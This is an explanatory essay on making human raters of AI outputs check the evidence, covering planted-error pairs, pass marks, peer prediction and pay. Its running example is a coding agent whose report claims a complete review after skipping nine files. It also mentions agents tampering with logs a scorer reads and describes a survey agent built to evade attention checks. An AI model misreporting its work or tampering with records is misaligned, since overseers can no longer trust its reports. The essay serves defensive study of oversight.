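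The table gives the expected results for three careless raters, assuming that the company shuffles positions in the pairs with known answers.

| Test | Always clicks the left report | Tosses a coin | Always picks the tidier report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pair, same positions: picks the same report again | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Repeated pair, swapped positions: picks the same report again | 0% | 50% | 100% |
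| Known answer, tidier report is worse: picks the better one | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Known answer, tidier report is better: picks the better one | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The rater in the last column does the most damage in the two-report model, yet has a perfect record for consistency.

### Why agreement is a poor test

How often raters agree with their colleagues can be a misleading measure of whether they check. Suppose again that 10% of raters check and pick report B 95% of the time, while the rest go by appearance and pick the false report A 70% of the time. On this pair, a rater who checks will agree with a randomly chosen colleague 38% of the time, compared with 55% for a rater who goes by appearance. If the company dismisses the raters who disagree most, it will lose its careful raters first.

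Survey research has a similar problem with reliability scores, which measure how consistently a person answers related questions. In *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures*, Hamby and Taylor (2016) surveyed university students and paid respondents, randomly assigning them to formats of differing difficulty. Satisficing in the first part of the study was associated with higher reliability in the second, and with closer agreement between measures of the same thing. But measures of different things also became harder to tell apart, which was the warning sign.

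Barge and Gehlbach found both effects in their student data. On a scale of skills learned at university, reliability was 0.901 among students with no signs of satisficing and 0.974 among those with the most. Students who gave identical answers throughout caused much of this rise, but reliability was still 0.921 without them. At the American university, satisfaction with one's main subject had no significant correlation with interpersonal skills among careful students (−0.06), but the correlation was 0.42 among the strongest satisficers.

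Low effort can also lower reliability, according to SIOP's *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), a guide from an association of workplace psychologists. A high score can therefore come from careful raters or from careless ones who share a shortcut, and a low score may mean only that the question is hard.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two public datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people score requests from 0 to 100 for how harmful they are. The researchers found pairs of similar items that the same person had rated and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

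The PRISM figure is less certain than it looks. A wider search of 43,933 pairs gives about 55%. But the search matched pairs by request, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs also had identical responses. In some of the other 71, the ratings may have been fair judgments of two different responses.

The researchers then examined 44 cases in which one person had given different scores to an identical response from the same model. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real opinion. For example, one person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14 cases, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. One person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four cases suggested confusion or careless reading. In one of these, the chatbot had repeated the user's words, and the rater scored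 it at both 47 and 1. In the remaining case, the rater probably had a real but unsettled view. These proportions describe only large contradictions, because the researchers had excluded repeats with a smaller gap between scores.

Rewording a request also changed people's scores. PluriHarms contains three pairs of requests that mean the same thing in different words, and the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to an equivalent request with different technical terms. In four other pairs, the researchers judged one request to be more harmful, but raters scored it more than 15 points lower than the other in 7.9% of comparisons.

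To see whether this matters for training data, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms rater. It divides the variance of a person's scores within one theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's scores. Raters with above-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests.

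The verdict depends a great deal on whose ratings the company keeps, but that doesn't show it kept the right ones. Requests within a theme can differ in how harmful they are. A rater who gives every privacy request an 80 will have a lower ratio than one who distinguishes a question about privacy law from a plan to stalk someone. The filter also removes the more permissive raters, some of whom may simply disagree with the others. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped the verdict on 17 requests, and using only the less consistent half flipped it on 11.

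Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't fully explain the contradictions, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and score clear-cut items consistently, and they vary with the wording and type of content. The attention checks are poor evidence, since a weak satisficer can pass them. The variation across content is better evidence, because random answers would produce contradictions everywhere. But a rater who reacts to an alarming phrase is also using an easy cue, so low effort could still explain some of the wording effects. The greeting is a clearer case, since being careful won't give a rater a settled opinion of "Hi there!".

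A repeat test can reveal only so much about effort, because a rater may contradict herself on a matter of taste simply because she has no firm preference. Questions of fact, such as how many files an agent opened, avoid this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving their ratings less weight, would produce a better reward model.

### Building planted-error pairs

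In a planted-error pair, the better-looking output has a flaw that raters can find only by checking. The original reports A and B can serve as one if the company attaches the logs. A's log shows that 31 of the 40 files were opened, while B's shows all 40 and the failed attempt to run the test. A rater can tell that B is the right answer by counting the files.

If every planted pair worked this way, raters could pass by always choosing the untidy report, so the company also needs pairs in which the finished-looking report is right. The neatest way to make one is to keep both reports word for word and change the logs. In the new version, A's log shows 40 files and a full set of successful tests, while B's log shows 31 files and no attempt to run the missing test. A rater who looks only at the reports tends to give the same answer to both versions and get one wrong. The company should give the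 two versions to different raters, or change the names and details and leave several weeks between them.

Before using a pair, the company should try it on two groups of people. One group sees only the reports. If 70% of them pick A, the pair is tempting enough, and the company has an estimate of *b*, the pull of appearance. The other group gets the logs, plenty of time and good pay. Their share of right answers is an estimate of *a*, the accuracy of raters who check. If they can't agree on the answer, the company should drop the pair.

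With these two figures, planted pairs can also measure the whole workforce. Suppose *a* is 95%, *b* is 70%, and ordinary raters pick B in 43% of the pairs where A is wrong. Solving the two-report formula for *v*, the share who check, gives

$$v = \frac{P(B) - (1-b)}{a + b - 1} = \frac{0.43 - 0.30}{0.65} = 0.20$$

So about 20% of raters are checking, well short of the 31% that B needs to win most comparisons.

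Planted pairs measure only the kind of checking they require. If every flaw is a missing file, raters may learn to count files and do nothing else. Some pairs should have logs that look equally complete and a flaw in the code itself, such as a bug in a file that both agents opened but only one described correctly. The pairs also need replacing, because people share what they learn. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher named Litman found social networks where people trade tips on getting into paid surveys.

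### Choosing a pass mark

Suppose that each rater gets 20 pairs in which the tidier report is wrong, and passes with at least 11 right answers. If the chance of getting each pair right is *p*, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=11}^{20} \binom{20}{k} p^k (1-p)^{20-k}$$

A rater who catches 35% of the flaws passes about 5% of the time, and one who catches 75% fails about 1.4% of the time. The test separates these two raters well, but a rater who guesses at random passes 41% of the time, and one who always rejects the tidier report always passes. So the company should add 20 pairs in which the tidier report is right and require raters to pass both sets.

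| Rater | Right when the tidier report is worse | Right when the tidier report is better | Passes both sets with a mark of 11 | Passes both sets with a mark of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the tidier report | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always picks the untidier report | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Leans towards the tidier report | 35% | 65% | 4.7% | Under 0.1% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 17% | 0.3% |
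| Checks but makes mistakes | 75% | 75% | 97% | 62% |
| Checks and is nearly always right | 95% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Adding the two scores together would hide the difference between a rater who always picks the tidier report and one who guesses at random. The first would get 20 out of 40, which is also the average score for guessing, and could seem merely unsure.

Raising the pass mark to 14 stops nearly all the coin-tossers but also fails 38% of the raters who check and get 75% right, or about 115 out of 300. Using more pairs works better. With 40 pairs of each kind and a pass mark of 26, a coin-tosser passes both sets 0.2% of the time and the 75% rater passes both 89% of the time. Rating all 80 pairs would take four hours at three minutes each, so the company would have to spread them over several weeks or give the second half only to raters with borderline scores.

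### Records of what the rater opened

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the rater didn't try or tried and ran out of time. Rating software can tell the two apart by recording whether each person opened the log, how far they scrolled and which files they looked at.

The record is most useful alongside the planted pairs. A rater who keeps giving wrong answers without opening anything probably needs a reason to check. One who opens the log and still gets it wrong may need more time, more training or a clearer screen. A rater with many right answers and no sign of opening the evidence is harder to explain. She could be lucky for a while, or she might have downloaded the files, learned the answers from someone else or given the job to an AI tool.

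On ordinary pairs, the record is weaker evidence. A rater who notices that a report contradicts itself doesn't need to open the log. Opening a log also takes only one click, and raters will click more often if the company pays or dismisses them based on it. The record can show that a rater didn't look at the evidence on the company's screen, but not that they read it.

### Raters who delegate to AI, and AI agents that pose as raters

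Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies, advertises "100% human" participants, but *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes that promise as under growing threat. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34.3% of people said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions.

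Westwood also built an AI agent that completes surveys by itself. It runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, with a prompt of about 500 words and an invented identity that includes age, income and education. It remembers its earlier answers, waits for a realistic reading time, moves the mouse like a person, and makes and corrects typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. On one question, humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. Response times, attention checks and click records can all fail to detect such an agent.

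Westwood's demonstration doesn't show how common such agents are. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish a person who gets help from AI, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that runs its own account on a recruitment site. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second, and that an agent with its own account would also have to get past checks on its identity, device and history. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can reproduce the result. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

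Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a Prolific-funded study of survey responses from 13 companies. Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of them, but about 16% of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The flagged responses were poor, whereas chatbots that took the same survey did better than people on nearly all measures, so the researchers concluded that the flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripts. In a trial, the tool had caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and cleared all 124 completed by people. With samples of that size, the true rate of either error could still be as high as 2.4%. Westwood pointed out that outsiders can't test the tool and that Prolific has a financial interest in the result.

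These studies concern surveys, and the rates could differ among people who rate outputs for AI training. The most likely problem with those raters is that one pastes the two reports into a chatbot and copies its choice. Planted pairs should catch her if she leaves out the logs, because the chatbot can then judge the reports only by how they look. If she includes the logs, a good model may well count the files correctly, and she will pass.

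Her ratings might be more accurate than before, but the company would no longer be getting the human judgment it paid for. If 100 raters consult the same chatbot, they will share its mistakes, and their votes together will be worth little more than one. On matters of taste, the reward model will learn the chatbot's preferences as if they were human ones. Planted pairs can't detect this when the chatbot gives the right answers. The company could run popular chatbots on its ordinary pairs and look for raters whose choices match one of them unusually closely. A match would be a reason to talk to the rater, but it wouldn't prove that she had used a chatbot.

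### Tired and distressed raters

A rater who passes a check in the morning may fail one that evening. In Barge and Gehlbach's surveys, the share of students who gave identical answers throughout a block rose between the first block and the last, from about 1% to 2.5% in Lithuania and from 2% to 5% at the American university. They suspected fatigue but noted that only an experiment could confirm it.

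A company can run that experiment by placing planted pairs at random points in each shift. To have a good chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 75% to 65%, it needs about 330 answers from the first half of shifts and as many from the second. That is about seven pairs each for a hundred raters but too many for one rater, so the experiment can test working conditions but not individual raters. The company will need more answers if raters differ widely in accuracy.

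The same method can test the effects of distress. Some raters spend hours on violent or abusive material, which plausibly changes how they judge the next output, though this is untested. The company could randomise the order of the work so that the same kinds of planted pairs sometimes follow distressing material and sometimes neutral material. If raters are less accurate or favour a different tone after distressing material, the remedy is breaks and rotation, since dismissing the lowest scorers would punish people for being given the worst assignments.

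### Before excluding anyone

Many people who fail a check can do the work properly. In a second experiment, Oppenheimer and colleagues put the check at the start and made anyone who failed try again until they passed. Fifty of 144 people failed at first, and 35 of them passed on the second attempt. Once they had passed, the people who failed at first answered the soda question much like everyone else, offering $2.13 at the store and $3.23 at the resort, compared with $2.02 and $2.96 from those who passed at once. Excluding them would have thrown away usable data. Making raters try again may help less, because reviewing nine files takes hours, while rereading an instruction takes seconds.

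Excluding satisficers doesn't reliably improve results either. In *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources*, removing them strengthened some correlations and weakened others, although the researchers had expected all of them to strengthen. A company that filters its raters should therefore compare the data before and after filtering, and check which raters were removed.

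The greatest risk is excluding raters who check carefully and disagree. One might read both logs, see that both agents opened all 40 files, and still prefer the one-line report because the user asked for a quick answer. Another might think a request is harmless when most of her colleagues find it alarming. Neither has made a mistake, and a rater who keeps disagreeing with the majority on questions of taste or values may be the only one who read everything. A company can avoid excluding such raters by counting only planted pairs whose correct answer depends on a fact, such as the number of files opened, and by having a person review a rater's failures before acting on them.

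## Paying raters to check

If a company dismisses raters who don't check but leaves the pay unchanged, their replacements have the same reason to skim. A rater who earns a dollar per pair and takes a minute on each gives up $2 if she spends two more minutes on the log. She gains nothing in return unless part of her pay depends on being right.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose the company compares a share *s* of her choices with trusted answers and pays her a bonus *B* for each match. Checking costs her *c* and raises her chance of being right by *g*. It pays for itself when

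$$s \times B \times g > c$$

The rater's base pay does not affect whether checking is worthwhile for her, because she gets it either way. If checking costs her $2 and 10% of answers are spot-checked, the bonus multiplied by the gain in accuracy must exceed $20.

On ordinary pairs, the better-looking report is usually the better one. If a rater is right 80% of the time when she judges by appearance and 95% of the time when she checks, she gains 15 percentage points, and the bonus must exceed $133 to make checking worthwhile. On pairs with a planted error, appearance misleads her. If checking raises her accuracy from 30% to 95%, she gains 65 points, and a $31 bonus is enough.

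The company can therefore get more from the same number of trusted answers by using them on planted pairs, as long as raters can't tell which pairs are planted. If a tenth of a rater's pairs are planted, any pair she opens could be one, so the $31 bonus gives her a reason to check them all. Random spot checks of ordinary pairs have the further drawback of rewarding raters who never check. With a $133 bonus, such a rater would collect almost $11 per pair on average, compared with less than a dollar under the planted scheme.

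The $31 figure is too low in practice, because the company also needs known-answer pairs in which the tidier report is right. If these make up half the known-answer pairs, a rater who goes by appearance is right half the time. Checking then adds 45 percentage points, so the bonus must exceed $44.

The scheme fails if raters can recognise the planted pairs, because they can check those and skim the rest. Even if a rater can spot only half of them, just about 5% of the pairs that look ordinary to her are planted, and the bonus has to rise from $31 to $58.

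Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, compared disguised and obvious test items. They hired 90 raters on Prolific to pick the safer of two answers in nine pairs and offered a bonus worth half the base pay for getting two test pairs right. Half of the raters saw test pairs that looked like all the others, and the rest saw the same pairs with an added instruction to select a particular answer. Raters who passed the disguised test got 92.2% of the other pairs right, compared with 81.1% for those who failed it. With the obvious test, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

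The disguised items separated good raters from bad ones somewhat better, but the experiment had no group without a bonus, so it can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful. The test items were also a risky choice for this purpose, because the researchers picked the pairs on which an existing reward model was most certain. Those pairs have clear answers, but the better answer probably also looks better, so a rater who never checks would pass. To detect weak satisficing, the company needs pairs with a clear answer that a reward model tends to get wrong.

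### Paying raters to agree with each other

Trusted answers are expensive, and for matters of taste they may not exist. Peer prediction works without them by paying each rater according to how her answers relate to other raters' answers. The simplest version pays her whenever she matches a randomly chosen colleague. More elaborate versions adjust for matches expected by chance, so a rater who gives the same answer to everything earns nothing extra.

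In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a version for comparisons, including those used in RLHF. Suppose one rater says that report A is better than report B. A second rater compares B with another report, C, and a third rater compares A with C. The first rater earns money if the second prefers C to B, and loses money if the third prefers C to A. If A really is better than B, C should beat B more often than it beats A. Chen and colleagues proved that honest answers are then an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by being the only one to change. They also proved that no other equilibrium in which all raters behave alike pays more.

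Their proof assumes that each rater has only one source of information, an independent, noisy impression of which report is better. But raters can also see which report looks more finished. Judging by tidiness also produces orderly rankings, so if every rater does it, the payments will be about the same as for honest judgments of quality. The same problem affects *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026), which extends the idea to ranked lists, with a payment for each pair of items that two raters put in the same order.

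Under the simplest scheme, a rater earns $20 for each match. We assume that on ordinary pairs, the report with the more confident ending is better 80% of the time, and raters who check are right 95% of the time and make mistakes independently. The table gives one rater's average earnings per pair, after the $2 cost of any check.

| | Her colleagues check | Her colleagues follow the confident ending |
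|---|---|---|
| She checks | $16.10 | $13.40 |
| She follows the confident ending | $15.40 | $20.00 |

A rater does best by doing what the other raters do, whether that is checking or following the ending, but everyone earns more if they all follow the ending. Raters who check match each other about 90% of the time, while raters who follow an unmistakable cue match every time. Raising the payment for matching wouldn't help because it would widen the gap in earnings.

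Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that this problem is general. They considered schemes that rely only on raters' answers and don't require the company to know in advance how those answers are distributed. For any such scheme, there are situations in which all raters are better off coordinating on an easily observed cue than doing the work. The scheme can't distinguish agreement on a cue from equally strong agreement on quality, so it pays the same for both, and observing the cue takes no effort.

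Gao and colleagues then compared two ways of using trusted answers. The first pays raters for matching the trusted answer on spot-checked items and a fixed amount for the rest. The lowest spot-check rate at which this works follows from the payment condition above. The second pays raters for agreeing with other raters on the items that aren't spot-checked. It needed at least as many trusted answers as the first for all the peer-prediction schemes they examined, even though it uses extra information.

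With a $133 bonus on spot-checked pairs and fixed pay on the rest, spot-checking 10% of pairs is enough to make checking worthwhile for raters. If the company also pays $20 for agreement on the rest, it has to spot-check 18% before a workforce that checks earns more than one that follows the ending. It has to spot-check 27% before a single rater gains by being the first to check, because she gives up her matches with everyone else.

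### Attempts to rescue peer prediction

In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018), Kong and Schoenebeck dispute the assumption that a payment scheme has to treat information that takes little effort to get the same as information that takes a lot. They assume that people who do the work can also predict the answers of people who don't. For example, someone who has looked up which US state is closest to Africa knows that the answer is Maine and that most people will guess Florida. Likewise, a rater who has opened the log can tell that a hasty colleague would pick report A.

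Kong and Schoenebeck's mechanism asks raters for both the superficial judgment and the careful one, and pays mainly for information that the superficial one doesn't already provide. In their example, ten people grade an essay by its length, writing style or quality, and good essays usually have good writing. Under an ordinary information-based payment scheme, a grader who judges only the writing style earns almost 99% as much as one who assesses quality. Kong and Schoenebeck instead measure how much information a grader's answers give about other graders' quality judgments among essays with the same length and writing scores. By that measure, the grader who assesses quality provides 2.8 times as much information as the one who judges only the writing style.

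For code reviews, the company would look only at pairs in which one report ends confidently and the other doesn't. It would pay raters for agreeing about which of the confident reports are false. A rater who always judges by the ending would give the same answer for every pair and earn nothing from this part of the pay.

The approach has practical problems. The company must know which cues raters can spot with little effort, or collect enough ratings to find out. If it adjusts for confident endings but not for length, raters can coordinate on length. At least two raters must also find careful rating worthwhile when everyone else skims, since a lone careful rater has nobody to agree with. In the essay example, the extra information is so small that the mechanism has to multiply it by about 424 to cover the careful graders' effort, which would also magnify any measurement error. *Learning and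 Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), a later paper that Schoenebeck co-wrote, describes the mechanism as a partial solution.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the comparison between peer prediction and spot checks. They measure any payment scheme by the share of tasks a company would have to spot-check to motivate raters equally well. In one simulation, simple agreement schemes did better than spot-checking 60% of the tasks.

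Xu and colleagues trace their conflict with Gao and colleagues to three assumptions in the earlier model. First, pay in that model is added up task by task, whereas Xu and colleagues rank raters by total score and pay by rank, which usually motivates people for less money. Second, the size of the spot-check reward is fixed, although a company can check half as often if it doubles the bonus. Third, raters who make no effort all receive the same misleading signal.

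That last assumption matters most for reports A and B. In the simulations, raters who made no effort answered at random, so agreement was a sign of effort. If these raters all follow a confident ending instead, they agree with each other without making an effort, and ranking raters by agreement puts them at the top. Xu and colleagues accept that such easy cues could support a very strong criticism of peer prediction. Their example is a rater who judges an AI's answer by how authoritative it sounds, because that is easier than finding out whether it is true.

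Peer prediction is promising against strong satisficers, who click at random, but it could make weak satisficing worse. Before paying raters for agreement, a company could use planted pairs to find out which kind of satisficing its raters are doing.

### Experiments on pay and quality

These theories assume that raters work more carefully when paid more, and the evidence for this is mixed. In two experiments on Mechanical Turk in 2009, Mason and Watts found that people who earned more did more work but not better work. Better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than the others. The form of payment did matter, since a quota system produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

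Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, got a different result. They asked 1,000 workers on the same site to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 spelling mistakes inserted. They offered everyone 50 cents. Some workers could also earn a $1 bonus by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, and others received the extra dollar whatever they did.

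| Offer, on top of 50 cents | Mistakes found, compared with no bonus |
|---|---|
| $1 for good work | 1.3 more |
| $1 for everyone | 1.3 more |

Ho and colleagues suggest that higher pay improved quality because workers feared losing the money. On Mechanical Turk, a client can reject poor work, and the worker then loses the payment and gets a lower approval rating. When the researchers promised the base pay to anyone who found a single mistake, workers who had no bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes. In the experiments that showed no effect of higher pay, the tasks may have been so easy that people already did them well, or the instructions may have made clear how much work was enough.

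Offering workers up to three times the pay led them to find only an extra 6.5% of the inserted mistakes. A quality bonus cost less than paying everyone an extra dollar, because some workers didn't earn it.

Extra effort is also unusually helpful in proofreading, since a second reading turns up more mistakes. Ho and colleagues tested four tasks and found that bonuses helped only on the ones where people who spent longer did better. They note that this fits a review of 74 earlier papers, which found that performance pay helps where extra effort improves results. Effort probably improves results when raters count files in a log. It is less likely to do so when they judge a program in an unfamiliar language, which may be why the accuracy payments in the study by Wen and colleagues didn't prevent so many mistakes. A company can test this cheaply by checking whether raters who spend longer on planted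 pairs get more of them right.

Very small bonuses may do little or even backfire. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which students did better on IQ questions when offered a large enough bonus, but worse with a tiny bonus than with none. Shaw, Horton and Chen tried 14 incentive schemes on Mechanical Turk, with bonuses of only 3 cents on top of base pay of 30 cents, and found little variation in quality.

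Two of those schemes still stood out. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) reports that workers in the control group averaged 2.08 correct answers. Punishing disagreement with other workers raised that average by almost half an answer, as did the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scheme in which people also predict what others will say. This somewhat supports peer prediction in practice, but the result would not carry over to pairs where most people share the same wrong first impression.

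### One bonus or many

A company could pay a single bonus to everyone who passes a test on planted pairs, or a smaller amount for each right answer. A single bonus is simpler, but raters who know the pass mark have no reason to do much better than it requires. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out how much this costs a company compared with an ideal in which it can observe effort directly. With *n* test items, the loss shrinks in proportion to

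$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}} \quad \text{for a single bonus, and} \quad \frac{1}{n} \quad \text{for pay that rises with the score.}$$

If the company goes from 100 items to 400, the loss falls by a little over half under a single bonus and by three quarters under graded pay.

The same paper estimates how much expert review it takes to judge one rater. On three of four preference datasets, experts would need to examine 100 to 500 of her choices, because most pairs were close calls. The researchers point out that a company with that many expert hours could have the experts do the rating instead. On the fourth dataset, where most pairs had a clear winner, far fewer choices were enough. Planted pairs with a factual answer also have a clear winner, which is another reason to use them.

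As a cheaper alternative, the researchers suggest repeating some pairs and paying raters for giving the same answer twice. This is effective against the raters in their model who answer at random, but a rater who always picks the tidier report would still earn the full payment.

### Paying for honest confidence

Some raters will check and still be unsure. A company can ask them how confident they are, but if it pays only for right answers, they lose nothing by claiming to be certain. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which people expect to earn most by stating the probability they actually believe. One example is the Brier rule, which pays

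$$M\,\bigl(1 - (1-q)^2\bigr)$$

where *q* is the probability that the rater gave to the report that turned out to be better, and *M* is the maximum payment. Suppose *M* is $10 and she believes that B has a 60% chance of being better. If she says 60%, she can expect $7.60. If she claims 95%, she can expect only $6.38, because the formula pays very little when a confident answer is wrong.

The logarithmic rule, which Kong and Schoenebeck use as an example, also rewards honesty. It pays according to the logarithm of *q*, so someone who gave the right answer a probability of zero would owe an infinite amount. The Brier rule never pays less than zero, so it is easier to use with real workers.

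However, a rater who never checks can honestly answer "50%" every time on a balanced set of planted pairs and still collect three quarters of the maximum Brier payment. To make a $2 check worthwhile at a 10% spot-check rate, *M* has to exceed about $99, compared with $44 for a plain bonus. A company that wants both checking and honest confidence could use the plain bonus to encourage checking and add a small Brier payment for the stated confidence. The Brier payment would at least discourage overconfident skimming, because a rater who gives the tidier report an 80% chance every time earns less than one who always answers "50%".

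### Hourly pay

Most of the $2 cost of a check in these examples is money the rater could have earned on other pairs. If she is paid by the hour and has no quota, spending two minutes checking the log is tedious but doesn't reduce her pay. If she would give up 20 cents to avoid the tedium, the bonus on planted-error pairs can fall from $31 to about $3.

An hourly wage doesn't by itself reward care, since a rater earns the same for reading slowly as for doing nothing. Ho and colleagues cite a study of a car-glass company whose workers did significantly better once their pay depended on the number of windows they installed. But a client who buys ratings wants them to be right as well as numerous. Horvitz, Schwamb and colleagues compared volunteers with workers under several pay schemes on a difficult real task, and found that financial incentives can speed up work but lower its quality.

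Hourly pay also loses most of its advantage if the company sets a strict time limit for each item, because a rater who falls behind may lose the job. Raters are most likely to check if they get an hourly wage, a realistic time allowance and a bonus for judging planted pairs correctly.

### Penalties and who stays

The payment condition depends only on the difference in pay between a right answer and a wrong one. A $31 fine for each mistake on a planted-error pair therefore gives a rater the same incentive to check as a $31 bonus for each right answer, but she may not accept a job that fines her for mistakes.

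Suppose she checks 100 pairs at a dollar each, which takes five hours. Ten of the pairs are planted, and she is right on 75% of the planted ones. She can expect about $332 in total with bonuses but only about $22 with fines. If fined, she will probably leave, even though she checked every pair. Companies usually can't make pay negative, as Xu and colleagues note, so in practice they would withhold earnings or reject work. That limits the size of the fine, but careful raters would still lose some pay.

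Raters who dislike risk may also leave, even if they would come out ahead on average. *How Humans Help LLMs* models people as averse to risk and quitting when the job is worth less to them than their alternatives. Skilled programmers tend to have better alternatives than most, so a harsh scheme could drive out the people best able to read the log.

Fines for disagreement would be worse, because careful raters are the ones who disagree most when few of their colleagues check. In the earlier workforce where only 10% check, a $1 fine for each disagreement would on average cost a careful rater 17 cents more per pair than a rater who goes by appearance, on top of the $2 cost of checking.

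The experiments on pay provide little evidence about which raters would leave. Ho and colleagues found no significant difference in how many workers finished under six combinations of base pay and bonus, but they tested a single short job with no fines. A company that introduces penalties should compare the planted-pair scores of the raters who leave with those of the raters who stay. If those who leave scored higher, the penalties are driving away the better raters.

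## Designing the rating task

A bonus gives raters a reason to check, but a poor rating screen can still make checking slow or impossible. Task design affects all three causes of satisficing in Krosnick's theory: difficulty, ability and motivation.

### What the rater sees

Even careful raters may prefer report A if they see only the results of a review and the files its agent skipped happen to be clean. To reward the agent that did the work, raters also need to see each agent's log. No published experiment appears to have shown an agent's log to some raters, withheld it from others and compared their choices, so the case for showing it rests on the earlier calculations and the theorem by Lang and colleagues.

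The main drawback is that logs are long. An agent that reads 40 files may log thousands of lines, and few raters will scroll through them. A summary panel can show the main facts beside each report, such as the files opened (31 of 40 for A, 40 of 40 for B), the tests attempted and their results. Each figure should link to the part of the log that supports it. The panel should also give the share of lines the agent read, because Smyth and colleagues found agents that opened every file but read less than half of the text.

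The figures have to come from the software that ran the agent's tools and be stored where the agent can't edit them, since some agents have tampered with logs they expected a scorer to read. Real logs may also contain customers' code and passwords. If they do, the company has to remove these or restrict the work to raters under a confidentiality agreement, which makes ratings more expensive.

### What the rater answers

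Raters can answer "Which is better?" quickly, but they can do so from a first impression, and they may not all understand the question the same way. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another, and a rater who sticks to one meaning will pass every consistency check.

The alternative is to have raters answer narrower questions before they choose. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia dataset that works roughly this way. Raters scored each of two responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose between them on a six-step scale and wrote a justification. Their overall choices closely followed the gap in helpfulness scores (correlation 0.90).

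Raters still often disagreed about the overall choice. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.49. It rose to 0.88 after Wang and colleagues set aside outlying ratings and removed the tasks on which raters were split, so the increase is partly a result of that filtering. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether scoring the parts first changed the overall choice. The best evidence on that question is still from Hosking and colleagues, who found that raters gave overall scores that matched the errors more closely when they had gone through a list of errors first.

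Narrow questions may also be easier to agree on. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), two people judged whether a response met a need that the task had never stated. They agreed on 87.8% of 98 items, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.76, but their overall preferences showed no comparable agreement. The sample is very small, and agreement doesn't prove that either person checked anything.

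*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) offers weaker support than its count of contradictions suggests. It compared users' votes with two automated methods, one that scores answers fact by fact and one in which GPT-4.1 makes an overall choice. The fact-by-fact method contradicted users 817 times, and GPT-4.1 did so 1,102 times. But GPT-4.1 rarely declared a tie, so it also agreed with users about clear winners more often, 2,298 times against 1,862. When both the users and the method picked a winner, the two methods contradicted users at similar rates, 30% for the fact-by-fact method and 32% for GPT-4.1.

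A stronger reason to rate claim by claim is that the rater has to open the log. For the claim "Review complete", she marks "supported", "contradicted" or "not settled by the record", and clicks on the part of the log that shows why. She might still click on a random line, but the company can spot that far more easily than a careless overall choice.

Judging claims can't catch everything, because a report can omit the nine skipped files without containing a false statement. Raters therefore also need to write down what the user asked for and compare it with the record. Rating takes longer as the number of claims grows, so the company has to limit how many it includes.

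### Endings

Most of Report A's appeal comes from its last line, so one remedy is to hide the closing summaries at first. Software restates the claims of both reports in the same plain wording, such as "The agent read every file". Raters judge these claims against the record and make a provisional choice, then see the full reports and choose again.

By counting the raters who switch from B to A once they see the endings, the company directly measures how much appearance influences them. Raters have to see the endings eventually, because users will read them and they often contain the most important disclosure. But a rater may stick with her first choice just to be consistent, and the software may restate a claim wrongly.

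Another method is to keep the work the same and change only the ending. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, use this logic to test AI models. They wrote four versions of each of 1,000 questions, with a misleading hint, a correct hint, irrelevant text or nothing added. Since the question stays the same, any change in accuracy must come from the added text.

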